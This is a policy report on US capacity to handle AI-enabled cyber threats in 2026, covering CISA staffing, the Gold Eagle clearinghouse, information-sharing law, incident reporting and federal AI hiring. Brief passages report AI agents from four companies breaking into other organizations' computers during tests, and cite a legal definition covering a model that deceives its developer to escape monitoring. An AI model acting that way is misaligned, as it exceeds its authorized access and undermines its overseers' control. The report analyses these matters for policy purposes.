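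But the losses went beyond the programs the administration disliked. About 1,000 people were fired or quit, which is a poor way to choose which skills to keep. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) gives the example of David Stern, the driving force behind a program that warned organizations about ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment. His work was much closer to CISA's core mission than countering misinformation was.

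CISA says the cuts to its partnership staff in the 2027 request would let it concentrate on coordinating the sectors. But it can't order a hospital or a utility to do anything, so its influence depends on advisers who visit, training courses, and people who answer the phone. Trump's own June order directs CISA to help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get better defensive tools, which would be hard to do well with fewer staff who know those organizations.

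How much harm the cuts have already done is less clear. House Democrats asked GAO in August to investigate, and acknowledged in their letter that little was known about the effects. Nobody has shown that a particular attack succeeded because CISA lacked staff. The best evidence that the cuts went too far comes from the administration. Mullin wants to refill about 600 jobs, and Andersen told reporters in September that CISA needed to hire more staff.

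## Channels that carry warnings into and out of government

Even with more staff, CISA would depend on others to tell it about new dangers. AI companies often learn of them first because they work with their models for months before anyone else can use them. The hospitals and utilities most at risk may be the last to hear. An awareness channel is a regular route for passing this knowledge to officials, or from officials to the people who need it.

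| Route | Does it exist? | Voluntary or compulsory? | Who runs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer to federal government | Yes, in several separate parts | Formally voluntary | The Commerce Department's testing center, the NSA, and Gold Eagle |
| Agency to agency | Yes, but without one office for AI threats | Agencies must have sharing procedures, but have wide discretion over what they send | Each agency |
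| Government to infrastructure operators | Yes | Operators can ignore the warnings | CISA, other agencies, and industry's own sharing centers |
| Whistleblower to Congress | Yes for federal employees, patchy for company staff | Voluntary | Inspectors general and congressional committees |

Developers can warn the government without a legal duty to do so, as three companies did when they reported their progress toward breaking encryption. But those companies chose to report and already knew whom to contact.

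The channels between agencies are the hardest to judge from outside. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2015 law requires agencies to have procedures for sharing threat information, in classified and unclassified form, with other agencies and with outsiders. If the NSA found during a classified review that a new model could break into a common type of hospital equipment, its director would decide when to share the result. Someone would then have to write a version that a hospital technician could read without a security clearance, and the procedures don't guarantee that this would happen quickly.

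### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse, carries warnings about software flaws that people have found with AI. The administration announced it on 14 July 2026. Companies can now find flaws much faster than software makers can fix them, and several companies may waste time on the same flaw.

CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has passed vulnerability reports between software makers and the people who find flaws since 1988. Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the details a software maker needs to reproduce the problem: the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker would need and, if possible, a working demonstration.

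Gold Eagle takes in reports in bulk and removes duplicates. Then someone has to confirm that each flaw is real and new. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory does this for CISA. The team's analysts compare a report with the public catalog of known flaws and with old cases before they open a new case.

A senior White House official told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers would then decide which flaws to fix first, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CISA and CERT/CC already share a method for this, which sorts flaws into categories of urgency rather than scoring them numerically.

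Reports that meet CISA's requirements open a case in VINCE, a web platform where the finder, the software maker and a coordinator can talk privately. VINCE remained CISA's main tool for this work, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). The software maker writes the patch. Gold Eagle is supposed to help get it to the people who need it, but can't order anyone to write or install a patch.

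Much of this process is therefore older than Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) identifies the new parts as joint management by several agencies and the use of advanced AI to sort large numbers of reports. Reusing the existing process is a sensible way to build something quickly, since software makers already know how VINCE works.

### Who takes part, and what the launch left open

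The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run Gold Eagle, and the Software Engineering Institute helped build its intake platform. The White House (2026) also credited "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" without naming them. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part because the company had promised to join the clearinghouse and to show officials its threat reports in advance (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

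When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data, a serious omission for a collection of unpatched flaws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) pointed out that companies also didn't know how to join or how Gold Eagle would work with existing sharing organizations.

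CISA answered some of these questions in August, saying that Gold Eagle would supplement private efforts and that people with traditional reports should keep using VINCE. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) adds that a report of an attack in progress is separate from a flaw report and still has to go through other channels. If an AI agent broke into a water utility through an unknown flaw, Gold Eagle might receive a report of the flaw while another office received the report of the break-in, and someone would have to notice that both were about the same incident.

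### The experts' doubts

A month after the launch, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that she saw "real value" in a clearinghouse that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she said CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a program of this size, and that without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Luta Security had already raised concerns in July about a clearinghouse without the internal capacity to process reports.

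Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target". A spy who broke into it could learn how to attack many products at once. She thought the Treasury was a poor choice to lead, because researchers and software makers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA. The administration had some reason to choose the Treasury, since large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws.

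Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, doubted that the government should be involved at all. He said private companies were doing "a great job" and that Congress had already made CISA responsible for raising awareness of flaws. He wanted the government to rehire CISA's staff and rebuild its relationships with industry.

Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, thought most people would still report a flaw directly to whoever maintains the software. He also thought the worry about false reports was out of date, because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. But he considered telling people about a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government."

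Some of these critics have a commercial interest. Chainguard runs Athena, one of several new industry hubs for coordinating fixes. Others include Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, and Akrites, from the Linux Foundation. Still, the worry about analysts is persuasive, because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027 and CISA has lost so many people. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving too.

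Stamos' argument is less convincing for small hospitals. Private hubs can help developers fix their code, but a hospital also needs to know which of a hundred patches to install first. Federal agencies know more than most companies about which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting.

Moussouris advised the government to record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The administration does not appear to have published results by early December, such as the number of flaws Gold Eagle had confirmed or the time taken to patch them. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws, so it is more than "assigned on paper", but nobody has publicly shown that it works.

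### Sharing centers and the AI-ISAC

Companies in the same sector pool reports of threats through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. If criminals send a new kind of fraudulent email to one bank, the banking ISAC can warn other banks the same day without having to name the victim. President Bill Clinton encouraged industries to form these centers in 1998. The banking, hospital and water sectors each have one.

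ISACs also pass on government advice. On 15 July 2026, CISA, the NSA and foreign partners published guidance on how companies should handle reports of security flaws. The next day, WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) summarized it for water utilities. But many ISACs charge fees, so the smallest organizations may not belong to one. In September 2025, CISA stopped funding the center that serves state and local governments, and the center began charging its members.

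The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information on AI security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from the Commerce Department's testing center and the national cyber director. Through it, a hospital could learn from a bank's experience with an AI-run attack, and AI companies could tell both of them what they had seen on their own systems.

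Nine months later, in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro (2026) were still calling for shared channels to give agencies early insight into AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted Congress to provide $500 million in matching credits for using frontier models to find and fix flaws.

Gold Eagle has taken over part of what an AI-ISAC might do, but it does not cover attackers' methods, attempts to copy a model by distillation, or agents that act outside their instructions. The White House's launch statement doesn't mention the AI-ISAC, so it doesn't show whether the administration has dropped the idea, absorbed it into the clearinghouse or still plans to carry it out. On this evidence, the AI-ISAC barely counts as "assigned on paper", because it was recommended in a plan, which is weaker than an order.

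### Legal protection for companies that share threats

A company that reports a security problem takes a legal risk. Customers might sue, regulators might use the report against the company, and journalists might obtain the report through a freedom of information request. If the company discusses the problem with a competitor, someone might accuse both of breaking antitrust law.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk. It is often called CISA 2015, but it does not directly relate to the agency with the same initials, according to Lawfare. The law lets companies monitor and defend their own networks and share signs of an attack with each other and the government. Companies that meet its conditions are protected from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims, and the government can't release what they share under freedom of information law. The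 government also can't use the shared data to regulate companies, according to CIO Dive.

These protections may not cover everything that companies send to Gold Eagle. K&L Gates warns against assuming that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. Independent researchers who find flaws have less protection. They rely on a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith research, which any administration can change and which doesn't stop a company from suing them. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said companies needed clearer protection, particularly before they disclose a flaw that has no fix.

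The act also predates modern AI. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. But he thought the act would "absolutely" benefit from mentioning distillation attacks. Protection for sharing a warning also doesn't excuse the event that caused it. If a company's own AI agent breaks into a stranger's network, the company could still be sued over the break-in, so its lawyers may tell it to say as little as possible.

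The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has lapsed twice, first for six weeks from 30 September 2025 and again from the end of January to early February 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December in a stopgap funding bill. As of 23 November, Congress had not agreed on a longer extension, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

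Few people in Congress oppose the act itself. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is blocking a long extension until it includes a ban on government pressure on social media companies over speech. The House homeland security committee unanimously approved an extension to 2035. Amendments to that bill would improve CISA's outreach to rural infrastructure operators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025), so Paul's block is also delaying help for operators such as rural hospitals. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to put the extension in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

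It isn't clear how much harm a short lapse does. The White House official who briefed reporters in July said that without the act, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". But Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing since the act first expired. He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. His members were already used to sharing, so they would probably be among the last to stop. Gold Eagle needs new participants, and a company is less likely to set up a reporting system when its legal protection might expire in a few weeks.

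### AI incident reports

Federal laws on reporting cyberattacks mostly put the duty on the victim. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital may have to report it, but the company that built the agent may not have to. Biden's 2023 executive order included a reporting rule for AI developers, which ended when the order was revoked. States have partly filled the gap.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline in the law |
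| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal infrastructure reporting law (2022) | Infrastructure operators covered by CISA's final rule, once it takes effect | CISA | 72 hours after a serious incident; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Federal health privacy rules | Hospitals and insurers that lose patients' data | Department of Health and Human Services | 60 days, if the breach affects 500 people or more |
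| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Developers of the largest models | California's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large frontier developers | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours, with the duty due to start on 1 January 2027 |

The 2022 federal law would require the most useful information. Victims would have to describe the affected systems, the flaws the attacker used, the attacker's methods and any clue to the attacker's identity, and CISA could use these details to warn other hospitals. But the requirement can't take effect until CISA issues a detailed rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and postponed the rule to May 2026. CISA's 2024 draft rule covered hospitals with at least 100 beds and small rural hospitals with the federal "critical access"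 designation.

California requires much less of developers. A report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language, and note whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the technical details that a hospital would need to defend itself.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, the theft of a model if someone is hurt, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes such a catastrophe more likely. The definition would usually exclude an agent that breaks into a company but hurts nobody, even though such break-ins are useful early warnings.

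State officials may forward these reports to Washington but don't have to. A federal reporting duty with a wider definition would be simpler for companies and more useful to CISA. The Super Intelligence Force could propose one, since its work includes reviewing reporting mechanisms.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower is most useful when a company or agency knows about a danger and keeps quiet. Federal employees can legally tell Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but intelligence employees must follow a narrower procedure. For example, an NSA tester who believes the agency has cleared a dangerous model can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

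An urgent concern has to involve something like a serious abuse or a violation of the law, and the definition excludes differences of opinion about policy. A disagreement over whether a model is too dangerous to release could easily look like a policy difference, so the procedure is better suited to exposing a cover-up than to getting a second opinion on a test result.

AI company employees who report problems have to rely on a mixture of laws, most of which Congress wrote to address other dangers. Federal law gives fairly strong protection to someone who reports that a company misled its investors, but it may give less to someone who reports that a model is dangerous, particularly if the company hasn't broken any law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover such cases.

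California's law protects employees who warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an alarming log would have to rely on other laws for protection.

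### From an AI company to a rural hospital

Suppose a model at an AI company finds a flaw in free software that displays medical images. A manufacturer has built this software into its X-ray archive, which a small rural hospital uses.

A warning about a software flaw could stop at the AI company that found it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in important software, and it had produced 26,153 findings by early September 2026. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only 2,736 of them in the company's public ledger and 202 that had been fixed. Many of the others may be harmless or false, so these figures don't mean that 25,000 dangerous flaws remained open. But somebody has to check them, and a flaw in a medical image viewer may not be among the first checked.

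The company then has to choose where to send the report. If it goes directly to the volunteers who maintain the software, they may fix the flaw without any official learning that hospitals are at risk. Reporting to the government has also become more complicated. CERT/CC announced that CISA would open its own platform, VINCE-NT, in September, and that after 17 November anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to use it. A company that kept using the old platform could reach CERT/CC and wrongly assume that CISA was handling the case.

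The report may then wait for an analyst, and the volunteers may be too busy to write a patch. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw after 45 days even if there is no fix, because secrecy doesn't stop other people from finding it. Hackers can now use AI to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within minutes.

Even a patch released quickly might not reach the hospital. The archive's manufacturer has to realize that its product contains the faulty code, test the patch and send out an update. If the manufacturer doesn't notice, the hospital's technicians probably won't either, since they may never have heard of the image viewer.

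CISA could warn hospitals directly, but Daniel says it has been sending fewer alerts. He also says NIST now adds explanatory details for only some of the flaws listed in its public database, and he blames both changes on cuts to staff and funding. The hospitals' ISAC could pass the warning on, if this hospital is a member and someone there reads its messages.

The hospital's technicians then have to install the update, which could mean taking the X-ray archive offline for several hours. The defensive tools promised in EO 14409 won't help much if nobody has time to use them. The hospital doesn't have to tell CISA whether it installed the update, so unless someone calls to ask, the government may not find out that the warning failed until after a break-in.

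## Whether the government has enough people who understand AI

A warning about an AI threat helps only if the people who get it understand it. The government needs specialists who can test a model, analysts who can interpret the results, and senior officials who know enough to act on them. Suppose a tester finds that a new model breaks into a common type of hospital pump in 10 percent of its attempts. An analyst has to find out how many hospitals use the pump and who is likely to get the model. A cabinet secretary then has to understand that a 10 percent success rate is dangerous, because an attacker who runs the model 50 times is almost certain to get in.

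### How many specialists there are

The Commerce Department's testing center had only 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute. The think tank still called the center the government's densest concentration of AI talent, and noted that intelligence agencies were increasingly asking the center for help. By a rough estimate, overlapping reviews of new models could need 40 testers at busy times. The NSA has far more technical staff, but it doesn't say how many of them test AI. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of EO 14409, has a few dozen staff. Horizon noted in June that some of those working on AI there had recently left.

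The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's cuts pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of government in 2025. That figure covers technology workers of every kind, most of whom probably never tested an AI model, so it doesn't show how many AI specialists left.

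Outsiders now have less data for judging whether the government has enough people who understand AI. Heckman (2026) reported on 1 December, in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website*, that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had disabled public access to two workforce dashboards. OPM called this a precaution while it reviewed how much of the underlying data people could access.

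### Pay

According to the America First Policy Institute, the maximum salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. The maximum for top executives, most of whom need Senate confirmation, was $250,600. The median software engineer at an AI company earned over $500,000. That figure is approximate because it comes from Levels.fyi, which collects pay reports from employees, but the gap is so large that the exact number matters little.

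Agencies can pay bonuses, but the cap on total pay limits their value. An agency may add 25 percent of salary a year, or 50 percent with OPM's approval. For someone at the top of the ordinary scale, a 25 percent bonus brings the total to $244,000. A 50 percent bonus would bring it to $292,800, but total pay can't exceed $250,600, so OPM's approval adds only $6,600.

A few special authorities allow even higher pay. OPM can lift the pay cap for certain jobs through "critical position pay", and the Pentagon can hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal pay scales. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit AI talent faster, but it didn't create any new ones.

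Besides taking a pay cut, specialists who join the government often have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies. For an early employee of a successful AI company, this could cost more than the pay cut. Some very good people have joined the testing center anyway, but it is hard to build a large workforce from people willing to give up that much money.

### The Tech Force and slow hiring

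The administration's main remedy is the US Tech Force. OPM launched it in December 2025 to place about 1,000 people, mostly early-career engineers and data scientists, in federal agencies for two years. Salaries range from $150,000 to $200,000, much more than entry-level government employees usually earn. The program drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month.

The recruits took much longer to start work. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had hoped to hire the full cohort as early as the end of March. By May the program had made roughly 200 hires, but only 10 of them had started. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is an increase of fewer than 90 people a month, which would bring the total to 1,000 around May 2027. Kupor has aimed for the end of 2026, and an OPM spokesperson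 told FedScoop "we are going to hit our goal."

In May, the program had made 200 hires but had only 10 people at work, which suggests that choosing candidates was not the main obstacle. The Institute for Law & AI found that OPM uses a hiring authority that avoids many of the usual rules, but that fellows still go through the normal channels for security clearances, which typically take months or more. At CISA, about 250 recruits were also waiting for clearances in September. Kupor said agency personnel officials were confused about which rules applied to the program, and the Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained about lengthy onboarding.

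OPM has also made it easier for agencies to use AI to evaluate applicants, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That may save time, but this stage of hiring was already working fairly well.

Even 1,000 fellows would not fill the gap in AI security. The Tech Force is a general program for modernizing government technology, and Kupor planned to have some of OPM's own fellows look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. Recent graduates can do that well, but they are unlikely to know how to test a frontier model for hidden dangerous skills. OPM's wider policy also favors beginners, with a goal that early-career workers make up at least 33 percent of hires from outside government, according to Newhouse (2026) in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*.

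The two-year limit means that the first fellows will leave in 2028, just when they know their agencies well. A House bill would give them a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). An older fellowship, the U.S. Digital Corps, was designed to lead to permanent jobs. It graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), but as of May, it had not taken in a new class since Trump returned to office.

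The Tech Force's cybersecurity path is the part of the program closest to AI security. OPM added it in April, and EO 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave OPM 60 days to expand it. In December, OPM was advertising for engineers to look for weaknesses across government systems and build defenses that use AI (Curi 2026, *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems*). The Pentagon's branch of the program, War Force, aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI and related fields (Jamison 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). Kupor's total of 500 doesn't show how many people either effort has recruited.

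| Remedy | Position in early December 2026 | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Tech Force | About 500 people at work in mid-November, against a goal of 1,000 | Partly staffed |
| Cybersecurity path and War Force | Recruiting, with no separate figure in Kupor's total | Partly staffed at best |
| Special hiring and pay authorities | Available before NSPM-11; agencies choose how much to use them | Depends on the agency |
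| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Draft recruitment website, withdrawn | Assigned on paper |
| AI for National Security Curriculum | Due on 3 October, with no duty to publish it | Assigned on paper, nothing further shown publicly |

### The reserve and the curriculum

NSPM-11 gave OPM until 3 October to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM could satisfy that wording without recruiting anyone. On 1 December, it briefly published a draft recruitment website by mistake. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots, and *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarized the newspaper's report. Volunteers would keep their ordinary jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, for example on where advanced models fail and how those failures affect critical systems.

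*Building AI Surge Capacity* argues for a way to bring in outside experts quickly, partly because keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries would be too expensive. The claim about expense is debatable. Paying 200 specialists $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, which is ten times the testing center's budget but about 4 percent of the administration's 2027 request for CISA. The pay cap is a bigger obstacle than the total cost. The argument about speed is stronger, since even a well-staffed agency might suddenly need someone who knows a particular model.

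According to the draft website, volunteers must be US citizens with security clearances. Few engineers at AI companies are likely to have a clearance, and the America First Policy Institute says that most of these companies' staff are foreign nationals. If OPM accepts only people who already have clearances, it will miss many of the people who know the newest models best. If it plans to clear volunteers itself, it needs to start months before an emergency. The focus on the Defense Department is also limiting, because CISA or the Treasury might need the same experts after an attack on hospitals or banks.

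The curriculum is aimed more directly at analysts and managers. NSPM-11 directed the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary to develop and introduce it by the same October date. It should teach national security staff to use AI within the rules and to understand what the newest systems can and can't do. It would probably not cover many civilian officials who work with hospitals and utilities.

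Past experience suggests that creating a course is easier than getting people to take it. In 2022, Congress required annual AI training for federal purchasing staff. The America First Policy Institute reported that the program had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, while the Pentagon alone employed 186,000 purchasing staff. Even if everyone who registered had worked at the Pentagon, the course would have reached only about 8 percent of its purchasing staff.

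### Analysts and senior officials

GAO found that none of the agencies' 2024 assessments of AI risk evaluated how serious each risk was. This is some of the best evidence on whether agencies have enough analysts who understand AI. Lack of knowledge was not the only reason for the gap, but judging how serious a risk is requires an analyst who understands both AI and the industry. For a water plant, for example, the analyst would need to know what a model can do and how the plant controls its chlorine.

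Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer with "significant expertise in AI". These officers mainly promote the use of AI within their agencies, so the people chosen for their knowledge of AI would not usually decide how to respond to a threat.

The Treasury Department had very limited involvement in AI policy before Anthropic's Mythos model, so Secretary Scott Bessent had to learn quickly. Horizon reports that he gathered the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and called its abilities a "step function change", meaning a sudden jump. This shows that a senior official without a technical background can grasp a danger and act on it the same day. It is less clear whether Bessent would have noticed the danger if Anthropic had played it down.

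The Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the start of February 2027, and its report may show more fully how well senior officials understand AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the force, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Studies of what officials understand

There is little direct evidence of how well officials understand AI. The Institute for Security and Technology asked 111 national security practitioners for their opinions, such as where defenses fell short. Many were worried, but people can worry about AI without knowing how it works.

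RAND's crisis games came closer to testing understanding, because players had to choose a response before they knew who or what was behind an attack. But most players in the first set of games were analysts, not current or former officials, and they played in groups, so the games are weak evidence of what a typical official knows. Neither the survey nor the games focused on congressional staff.

A better study would give a random sample of officials a real test report on an AI model, with the secret details removed, and ask what it implied and what they would do. Researchers could compare their answers with those of the people who ran the test. This would also show whether testers explain their results clearly, since even a well-informed reader can misunderstand a confusing report.

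### Expertise in Congress

Members of Congress need to understand AI to write laws about it and to question what agencies tell them. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Politico that they would have to "dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress" to legislate meaningfully. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* quotes the remark. Its title refers to the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own scientific advisers until it closed in 1995.

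Congress now gets technical help from several sources. Fellowships such as TechCongress put technologists in congressional offices. The Congressional Research Service explains policy to members and their staff, but it isn't responsible for testing AI models. By July 2026, it had published a careful analysis of EO 14409.

GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 and has reported on how AI models behave. According to a FedScoop headline from November 2026, GAO said that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had produced viable terror plans in a test. Reports like this are valuable because Congress can get them without relying on the companies or the White House. They will remain valuable only if GAO stays independent. Senate Democrats pressed Eric Ueland, the nominee to lead GAO, about its independence in November.

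Companies supply expertise too. The Federation of American Scientists notes that lobbyists for the largest AI developers have been offering lawmakers draft bills, including one that would let the government block a model's release or use. A company may sincerely want such a law but could still write the definitions so that the law mainly restricts its rivals. Committee staff need enough technical knowledge to notice when this happens. The federation also offers lawmakers ready-made proposals, but admits that its small AI team cannot easily meet the demand.

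### Borrowing experts from companies and laboratories

Many of the people who know the newest AI models best work for the companies that sell them. About 40 companies were Tech Force partners by May 2026, up from about 20 when the program started. They train fellows and can lend the government experienced managers. The partners include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which all develop AI models and could gain or lose from the government's decisions. Companies seem to have lent few managers so far, with only three or four joining in May.

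In March, the Justice Department approved OPM's plan to let these managers keep their deferred compensation, which is pay their companies have promised them for later. Many good managers would refuse to join the government without such an arrangement, but ethics experts were uneasy about it. A manager who expects a large payment from an AI developer has a reason to go easy on that company, perhaps without realizing it.

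The reserve raises a similar problem. Its volunteers would probably be special government employees, temporary staff who can work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. OPM says they would never advise on matters tied to their employers, and it is still working on the detailed rules. Dan Meyer, a partner at the law firm Tully Rinckey, told The Washington Sun that such arrangements had been tried before and were "difficult".

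If the ban covered only a volunteer's own employer, an OpenAI engineer could still recommend delaying an Anthropic model, which would help OpenAI. OPM could prevent this by barring volunteers from any decision about a frontier developer, but it would then lose their advice on the subject they know best.

Company ties can also make a good candidate politically unacceptable, as when the White House removed former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns from the testing center after four days.

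Agencies can avoid some of these conflicts by borrowing experts from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows these temporary assignments and lets agencies share the cost with the lending institution. These experts usually have less stake in which company succeeds, though their institutions may benefit from more federal research money. But fewer of them have built or run a frontier model.

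The government should choose its experts according to how much a task would let them favor an employer. A company engineer has little opportunity to do so when teaching analysts how agents fail or helping a hospital remove an intruder from its network. Permanent staff should decide whether to hold back a model, because that decision offers much more opportunity for favoritism, and outside experts should answer specific technical questions in writing.

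This requires permanent staff who can recognize poor advice. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, whom Wolfram quotes from The Washington Sun, says outside advisers alone would be a "band aid". The reserve could be very useful to an agency that already has a few good testers, but an agency with none would have to trust the volunteers' advice even when their employers had money at stake.

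## What the incidents of 2026 showed about the government's response

Three episodes in 2026 give some evidence of how the government handles real AI security threats. In April, Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two newer models offline. Between July and September, it emerged that AI agents from four companies had broken into other organizations' computers during tests.

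### Mythos Preview, April to June

The government learned what Claude Mythos Preview could do from Anthropic, which briefed senior officials on how people could use the model for attack and defense. The briefings included staff at CISA and the Commerce Department's testing center, according to a company official cited in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. About a week before the model's limited release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of leading technology companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*.

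On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and gave it to 12 companies, and later to about 40 more, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. In a letter, 35 House members noted that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026).

The Treasury reacted immediately. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest banks to a meeting on 7 April. Five chief executives attended, including those of Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. Ten days later, both banks were testing Mythos on their own systems. They may have planned the tests before the meeting, but the meeting is still the best example in the three episodes of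 a federal warning reaching people who could act on it.

The warning reached few people outside the meeting. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the meeting produced no rules, no written record and no public statement. Small banks and hospitals had no written advice to act on, and the executives who attended had no document to show their security staff.

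Most agencies couldn't use the model themselves. On 14 April, the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed people who had offered to help, saying that officials were working on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version" to agencies. Three days later, a spokesperson for the White House budget office, where Barbaccia works, said the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies" (Nextgov/FCW, *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'*, 2026).

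The NSA had the model by 19 April, Axios reported. At the time, its parent department, the Pentagon, was arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Axios reported two days later that CISA had been in the company's briefings but had no access to the model. This was an odd order of priority, because hospitals and utilities look to CISA for advice on which flaws to fix first. CISA got full access around the second week of June, about nine weeks after the announcement. Even then, the Office of the National Cyber Director had not given it clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

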